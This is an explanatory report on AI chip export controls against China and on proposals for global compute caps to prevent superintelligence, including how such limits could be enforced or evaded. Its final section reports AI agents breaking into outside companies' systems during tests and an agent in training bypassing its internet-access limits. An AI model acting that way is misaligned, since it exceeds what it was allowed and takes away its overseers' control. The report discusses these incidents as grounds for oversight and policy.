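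The rules had also let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends no chip to the customer. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, so the limit is low enough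 to affect training runs of that size.

The new rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. Smuggling is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

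*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains why such losses are hard to prevent. The controls rely on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it moves through a third country, and stop a banned customer from getting the same computing power through a cloud service, but they don't provide the means to do any of this. The November rule requires suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, which depends on honest records and on companies investigating thoroughly even when the findings could lose them a sale.

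### What China can make for itself

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Huawei's production with Nvidia's. Estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 AI chips, while Nvidia made four to five million. At the high estimate, Huawei made about 9 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, with under 3 per cent as much total computing power. In December 2025 McGuire expected the computing power figure to fall to 1 per cent by 2027, as Nvidia's chips improved and SMIC stayed at the 7-nanometre generation.

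Even Huawei's 2025 output overstates what China could make alone. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's best model at the time, the 910C, uses two dies, so these would be enough for about 1.5 million chips, or nearly four years of production at the high estimate. McGuire suggests that few or none of the dies in these chips may have come from SMIC.

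McGuire worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden and argues for keeping the controls, but independent assessments broadly support his view of the manufacturing gap. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC and Chinese memory three to four years behind the leading producers.

Memory may now be the tighter limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, and Huawei does not disclose who makes the HBM it uses. CXMT, China's biggest maker of working memory, has reportedly begun early production runs of a recent type of HBM. It earned about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, so it can afford to keep trying.

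Part of McGuire's forecast already looks too pessimistic about China. He expected Huawei to make nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until late 2027. In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's current chips in one data centre. But an announced launch date is little evidence of how many chips Huawei can make, and leading Chinese AI companies still depend largely on Nvidia for training.

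China has also started to make its own lithography machines. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned firm, Aishengna, planned to make about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Her source said that the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Even poor machines would give Chinese factories a fallback if the Netherlands stopped selling them DUV equipment or repairing the machines they have.

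EUV is further off. Reuters' sources said a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, using parts from old equipment and second-hand markets. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, mainly because the builders could not get optics as good as Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

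In the autumn of 2026 another Chinese company, Landau Flint, showed an EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that the company expects regular production in three to five years. One of its smaller models produces a little over 15 watts, and commercial machines need hundreds. All these dates come from anonymous sources or from people with reasons to sound optimistic, so they are more useful for seeing what remains difficult than for predicting when it will be finished.

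### How far Chinese models trail

The chip controls were meant to hold back Chinese AI, but the gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap between their chips. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

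McGuire writes that the compute used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year. If compute were all that mattered, a seven-month lag would mean that Chinese developers had a 2.3-fold shortage (4.2^(7/12)), and a tenfold shortage would put them 19 months behind. The actual shortage is probably larger than 2.3-fold, so Chinese companies must be making up for some of it in other ways. They rented chips abroad, used chips stockpiled before each ban, and found more efficient training methods. DeepSeek designed its V3 model around the H800's slow connections. American companies also accuse Chinese rivals of training on the answers of American models, which would transfer some of the benefit of American compute to China.

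Tests may also understate the lag, because a developer can prepare a model for well-known tests more easily than for ordinary work. They also don't measure how many people a model's owner can serve. A country short of chips may train one excellent model but be unable to run it for millions of customers, or to carry out as many experiments for the next one as its rivals.

### Did the controls slow China or build a rival?

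Several kinds of evidence suggest that the controls slowed China. DeepSeek has repeatedly called its lack of compute its biggest constraint, and Reuters' sources inside the Chinese programme said that the restrictions had held back the country's chipmaking for years. Chinese companies also behave as if chips are scarce. According to McGuire, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Huawei's Eric Xu has reason to boast, but he admits in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* that his company cannot make enough chips even for customers in China.

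A competing view is that the controls behind this slowdown also pushed China to build a chip industry that will soon need no foreign suppliers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls limit China's access in the short term but have made its push for self-sufficiency more united and urgent. Public money and government purchasing rules have given Chinese suppliers customers that used to buy abroad. An article from Brookings, an American research institution, points to Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone, which contained a 7-nanometre SMIC processor that few outsiders had expected. According to ServerNews, Xu claims that Huawei now outsells Nvidia in China and says that customers accept slower chips because nobody can cut off the supply.

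The strongest version of this reading does not fit the timing. China announced a plan to build up its chip industry in 2015, and in 2019 it began a drive to recruit experts from abroad. It would have tried to replace foreign suppliers even without the controls. But Chinese companies had little reason to buy inferior local products while they could get better ones, and the controls gave them one. Much as the Montreal Protocol did in the chemical industry, the controls guaranteed sales to whoever developed a substitute.

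The 600,000 H200 chips stored in Hong Kong are the best evidence that Beijing takes self-sufficiency seriously. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, which calculates at the same speed as an H200. The stored chips therefore matched about a million 910Cs in computing power, and a million chips was McGuire's middle estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2026. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better. But China then held back the better H200 as well, which suggests that it was protecting Huawei's market.

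Both readings can be right, because they concern different periods. The controls could leave China with less compute in 2026 but also lead it to have its own EUV machines in 2030 instead of 2040. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the years before 2030 matter. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and that Chinese developers adapted with more efficient models and software. Up to 2026, the evidence that the controls slowed China is stronger than the evidence that China has successfully replaced the restricted technology, since its replacements are still mostly prototypes and plans.

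### Which prerequisites a government can hold

The table compares what people gain from a single leak and how long each control lasted.

| Prerequisite | What one leaked item provides | How long the control held |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Unlimited copies | Hardly at all for PGP; most of a decade for the default settings of commercial products |
| Computer designs, for the Soviet bloc | A model to imitate | About five to seven years for each product, partly for other reasons |
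| Finished AI chips | The computing power of one chip | Partial from the start |
| EUV machines | Parts and a design to study | Since about 2018, perhaps until 2030 or later |

Scarcity explains only part of these differences. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, yet the chips still get past export controls because each is small, valuable and useful to anyone with a server. An EUV machine weighs up to 180 tonnes, and its owner needs a steady supply of parts and technicians. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Controlling these machines also lets a government limit production of all the chips they make, without having to track millions of them individually.

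Nobody can keep even a machine like this to themselves forever once others know it works. ASML needed 18 years to get from a prototype to commercial chips. The Chinese team hopes to do it in about five, with the help of people who have done it before. If it succeeds in 2030, the block on EUV will have lasted about 12 years, longer than the Soviet lag on any of the copied computers. The team would still have to match the reliability of ASML's machines and build its own in large numbers, while ASML keeps improving its machines.

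*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of a Chinese model but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Once a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, anyone can copy them as easily as PGP. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still cut people off, though not very precisely. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company had no quick way to separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

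## The case for and against restricting the computing behind advanced AI

The United States uses export controls on chips to keep China behind in computing. Some researchers want a limit on computing that would apply to everyone, including Americans. They hope to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task) because they think nobody could control it. Nobody has built such a system, so a limit that worked would prevent its invention, not just its adoption.

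### What the proposals would restrict

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) called for limits on the total computation used to train a neural network and on the speed at which a trained network may run. The speed limit would let people keep up with what a system is doing. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies. He wanted to stop at about the level of GPT-4, or 10²⁵ FLOP, but left the exact limits open. Under his plan, the American government would first ask companies to stop larger training runs. It would then make them register any run above a hundredth of the limit, and large clusters of chips would need regular authorization from a remote custodian to keep working. A United Nations agency would later monitor the chips directly.

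A chapter of his 2025 essay, *How to not build AGI*, gives starting limits of 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A year earlier, he had wanted to stop at 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the new total. Outside estimates put the largest training run of mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new limit would have allowed a run about twice as large.

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4's training is estimated to have used. Developers could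 still use existing models, but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. For any run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 are worth about $500,000) would have to keep them in a declared facility. The treaty would also ban some research and might last for decades.

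The 10²⁴ limit predates the draft. *Taking control* (2023) recommended the same figure, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Other plans set different limits. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), one would let only a joint international laboratory work above 10²³ FLOP and would ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

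In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed first making people legally liable for harm done by AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, as quoted by Windows Central, to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed a permission every week.

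| Proposal | Limit on training | Limit on running models | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How to not build AGI* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Until people decide that going further is safe |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for existing models | None, but inspectors monitor large clusters | Possibly decades |
| *d/acc* | No fixed number | 90–99 per cent less compute for every industrial use | One or two years |

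In 2026, people in the AI industry twice called for a slower pace rather than a ban. Employees of AI companies did so first, in a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Neither commitment limits how much compute a company may use.

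No government had set such a limit by the autumn of 2026. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California and New York use thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to determine which developers must assess risks or report incidents, but developers that comply may train models of any size. In late September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as self-policing. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad restricts compute, but only for Chinese companies.

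### Why compute, and how well it fits

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while developers can calculate in advance how many operations a training run will take. Chips can do more operations per second if each one is less precise. To keep developers from exploiting this, the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

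Even a precise count of training compute is only a rough guide to danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. For example, developers can get better answers from a finished model by running it longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. Lennart Heim and Koessler, who are more favourable to thresholds, recommended them that year as a first filter for models that need closer study. Scher and colleagues would give thresholds a much larger role, since their treaty would forbid a training run without anyone showing that the model would be dangerous.

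The second reason for limiting compute in particular is its cost. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Aguirre estimates that a good gaming card would take around a thousand years to reach 10²⁵. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to break any of these limits by accident.

Whether a company or state could secretly break a limit on computing depends on where the limit is set. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in three months. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 325 chips, worth some $10 million, while a run of 10²⁷ would take 325,000 chips, worth $10 billion and drawing several hundred megawatts. The larger cluster would be hard to hide. The smaller one would fit in an ordinary building, and smugglers have probably taken many times that number of chips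 into China. A lower limit leaves more room for error about what is dangerous, but it is much harder to enforce.

This explains why the two camps disagree about how intrusive enforcement would be. *How to not build AGI* claims that checking compliance would involve only a handful of large companies, because few firms make the chips and the machines that print them. That is plausible for a limit of 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues expect to need intelligence agencies, records of electricity use, surprise inspections and rewards for informants, because chip makers can report new sales but don't know where every old chip is now. Under their proposal, countries would have 120 days to find and declare their large clusters.

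Chips have one advantage over uranium in that manufacturers can build locks into them. A chip could report its location, connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop after a set number of operations until someone renews its licence. Similar hardware already disables stolen phones. Scher and colleagues think such locks are not ready to be trusted for this, because the owner of a hidden chip could decline to install the software, and that inspectors would at first need to be physically present with the machines.

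### How long a limit would last

A limit on compute gets weaker every year, because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the number needed falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what once took 10²⁴ × gᵗ. It matches an old run of 10²⁶, roughly the scale of the largest models of early 2025, when gᵗ = 100, or

t = ln(100)/ln(g).

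The same reasoning applies to the 16-chip limit. One H100 can do the work of 16 after ln(16)/ln(g) years.

| Yearly improvement, g | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches an old 10²⁶ | Years until one H100 matches 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Aaron Scher of MIRI and colleagues use the lowest rate, from a 2024 study of language models. Epoch AI estimated a rate of about 6 in December 2025. In the same month Scher argued that the rate might be as high as 60 for developers catching up with what others have already achieved. Even at the lowest rate, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that campaigners recommended in October 2023 allowed about nine times as much by the time MIRI proposed it again two years later.

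Governments could lower the limit each year to compensate. At a rate of 3, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years, an amount of computing that 16 H100s can perform in three days. Inspectors would then need to watch machines that small businesses and universities own. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Monitoring also gets harder as chips get cheaper. Aguirre estimates that if prices keep falling as they have, a top gaming card could match the speed of some of the clusters for which he once wanted to require licenses within about a decade.

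These figures are based on g staying the same under a limit, but a limit would probably affect it. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so less training means fewer tests. Some methods also help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested earlier innovations on small models and could account for only a small part of the efficiency gain that others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They attributed most of the rest to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run, above all the switch to the transformer. If they are right, researchers confined to small runs would improve much more slowly. Developers who catch up quickly also train on the answers of larger models, which would stop improving if nobody could train larger ones.

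On the other hand, a limit could encourage laboratories to use compute more efficiently, since inventors tend to economise on whatever is scarce. DeepSeek did so when export controls left it with slower chips. But compute is already the leading laboratories' largest expense, so they have had strong reasons to save it for years. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would therefore probably slow progress in efficiency, while one of 10²⁷ would leave nearly all current experiments legal and might hardly affect that progress.

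Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable rather than rely on a slowdown, because otherwise better methods would replace the missing compute. Methods can also improve suddenly. One estimate is that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at a threefold improvement per year, and an approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think the ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview researchers and protect those who report violations. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea". It is the weakest part of the plan, because telling forbidden ideas from permitted ones is harder than counting chips, and able people may leave the whole field, as some Italian scholars left mathematics.

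Developers could also evade the limit by dividing a large run among many small sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that eight groups of chips could train a small language model about as well with 500 times less communication. The next year the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents, using roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6 per cent of MIRI's limit.

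At 40 per cent of top speed, a cluster of 16 H100s performs 2 × 10²³ operations a year. Five such clusters, each too small to need declaring, could reach 10²⁴ in a year, but reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take about 500 clusters and $250 million of chips. To prevent this, the draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work together, and limits memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each adjustable number in a model, so a single site could train a model with at most 80 billion of them. Larger models would have to be split between sites, which requires much more communication. A developer could therefore exceed the limit modestly in secret by spreading the work across sites, but this would be a poor way to build a model as big as the largest ones.

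### Would rivals keep to it?

If only the United States stopped developing more advanced AI, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that a limit must cover the whole world, with the United States and China each checking the other's compliance by its own means. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If those measures failed, members could "disrupt" a project by other means, possibly including sabotage or force. Enforcing the treaty that way could start the kind of conflict it was meant to prevent.

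Inspection may not be enough even if both powers sign a treaty. In the earlier example of two strong rivals, an agreement failed if inspectors missed too many violations, and threatening to respond later was useless if the first country to develop the technology won outright. Superintelligence might allow such a win. A single hidden success would also defeat the treaty, whereas nuclear controls have survived several hidden successes.

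Aguirre answers that nobody can win the race, because nobody could control a superintelligence, including the country that built it. If leaders believed this, they would prefer mutual restraint to developing the technology alone, and neither country would need inspectors to make it hold back. He compares this with the last years of the Cold War, when both sides came to see that nobody could win a nuclear war. That realisation rested on decades of physics and the destruction of two cities, whereas the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence rests on arguments and on the misbehaviour of weaker systems. Many AI developers reject the claim. The dispute about rivals is therefore largely about how dangerous the technology is, since a leader who thinks the danger small or manageable will want to build it first.

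The belief that there is a race also keeps it going. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him.

### One kind of system, or computing in general

Hospitals, weather forecasters and film studios use the same sort of chips as AI companies. They would lose less from a proposal that restricts one kind of system than from one that restricts computing as a whole. A ceiling on the size of a training run restricts only one kind of system. A laboratory could still do a thousand runs below it, and anyone could keep using existing models. Many of the most useful scientific systems are far smaller than the proposed ceilings. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, according to Aguirre. Scher and colleagues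 would also let officials approve runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Their rule on clusters reaches further, covering every supercomputer, including those that model the climate and never train an AI system. The owners could continue their work but would have to move their chips into declared facilities, admit inspectors and give two weeks' notice before transferring any. Buterin's pause would be the least selective measure, because chips without a signature would stop working, whatever their use. A hospital that relied on industrial AI chips to read scans would lose the use of them, as would a laboratory building a new model.

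A ceiling on computing restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones of the same size. *How to not build AGI* proposes holding developers strictly liable, without proof of negligence, for systems that combine high capability, high generality and the ability to act on their own. A system lacking one of the three, such as a self-driving car or a highly capable program that only answers questions, would face lighter rules. This targets the systems that worry people much better, but courts would have to decide how general or independent a system is, usually after somebody had built it. That is too late if the danger is losing control.

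The medical exception has a similar weakness. A model that can read the whole medical literature and plan experiments is close to a general-purpose model, so companies would have good reason to describe their models as medical.

### Who would hold the switch

Anyone able to stop the world's AI chips would have enormous power. Under MIRI's draft, a council of two governments, one of them a dictatorship, would hold that power at first, and states would keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but consider the present course worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison assumes someone will build a superintelligence soon and manage to control it. For readers who doubt this, the plan would impose the certain burden of inspections to prevent a tyranny that is only speculative.

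Under a licensing system like Aguirre's, the authority could cut off one country or company and leave the rest running. Buterin's proposal would avoid this by using the same weekly signatures to unlock every chip, so no one could disable a rival's machines without disabling their own. A body whose signature was required could still blackmail the others by threatening not to sign.

America's wartime secrecy orders were easy to impose and hard to lift. Under MIRI's draft, the director-general could also tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The original limits would be harder to lift, because either the United States or China could veto any proposal to relax them. Whichever country was behind in AI could keep them in force for its own advantage long after the danger had passed.

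### The cost of waiting

If advanced AI would cure diseases, some people it could have saved will die during a delay. Aguirre accepts that cures, longer lives and clean energy would be almost purely good, but he argues that smaller systems can probably deliver many of these benefits, though more slowly, and that people can always build larger systems later. He cites the economist Michael Webb's guess that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. Building larger systems later wouldn't save those who die in the meantime, so the number of these deaths matters.

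About 60 million people die each year. If unrestricted AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lose 60 million lives, or about 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent nine-tenths of deaths, the delay would have to reduce that chance by about 6.6 points. Scher and colleagues treat a 10 per cent risk of extinction as reason enough to stop, but the case for a delay depends on how much it would lower that risk, which depends on whether researchers would use the time to learn how to make AI safe.

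Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The 10 per cent figure comes from surveys of opinion, and the medical benefits are just as speculative. Anyone who also counts the lives of future generations will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. Even someone who counts only people now alive could favour a delay on fairly modest assumptions, unless they expect AI to quickly eliminate most causes of death.

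### Models that already exist

By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. A ban on new models would not remove these, so Scher and colleagues try to prevent them from being improved with the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. This limit is the easiest of theirs to break, since a single undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40 per cent of top speed, could exceed it in about six months.

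They also warn that a limit on training must come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. After that, governments would also have to control how people use chips, which would be far more intrusive. Companies have released much more capable models since the 2025 draft, and OpenAI's systems have already attacked another company's computers without being told to. A treaty that only restricts training would therefore cover less of the problem now, or in 2028, than it would have in 2025. It could still help, because more capable models could do more harm.

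### What companies have given up without a law

The attack took place in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

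OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training bypassed its limits on internet access. The company said it would resume only when it had better safeguards, so the length of the pause was still unknown in early October. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work within days when its own systems alarm it, even with rivals close behind. But they were very short. The compute used for leading models has recently grown 4.2 times a year, which is about 6 per cent in two weeks. Each company stopped only particular work and expected to resume it, so none of them gave anything up. The companies had not promised to do more. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead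 over its competitors, Semafor reported. Amodei's call for coordination seven months later fits that position, since a company that will stop only when its rivals do needs a way to get them to stop.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked at more ordinary AI projects. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 77 of them, the organisation had already put the system into use. Ethical objections, most often about discrimination or privacy, played a part in 81 of the 91.

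The database over-represents scandals, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI. The respondents described 12 abandoned projects, most of which ended before anyone used the product. Technical difficulties contributed to 11 of the 12 and ethical concerns to three. Respondents also named five projects that they thought their organisations should have dropped but didn't. A survey this small can't show how common any of this is, and none of the projects was an attempt at superintelligence. The survey does suggest that organisations drop AI projects quite often, mainly because the projects are failing or cost too much.

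Many of the abandoned systems came back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in one American city but carried on in another, and the recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its software but kept selling the rest. Respondents to the survey expected to return to their projects when they had more time or staff, and one organisation that gave up building its own language model found it cheaper to buy one. A limit on compute would add expense and legal risk, which already lead companies to abandon projects. But a project stopped because of its cost can restart when the cost falls, and training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year.
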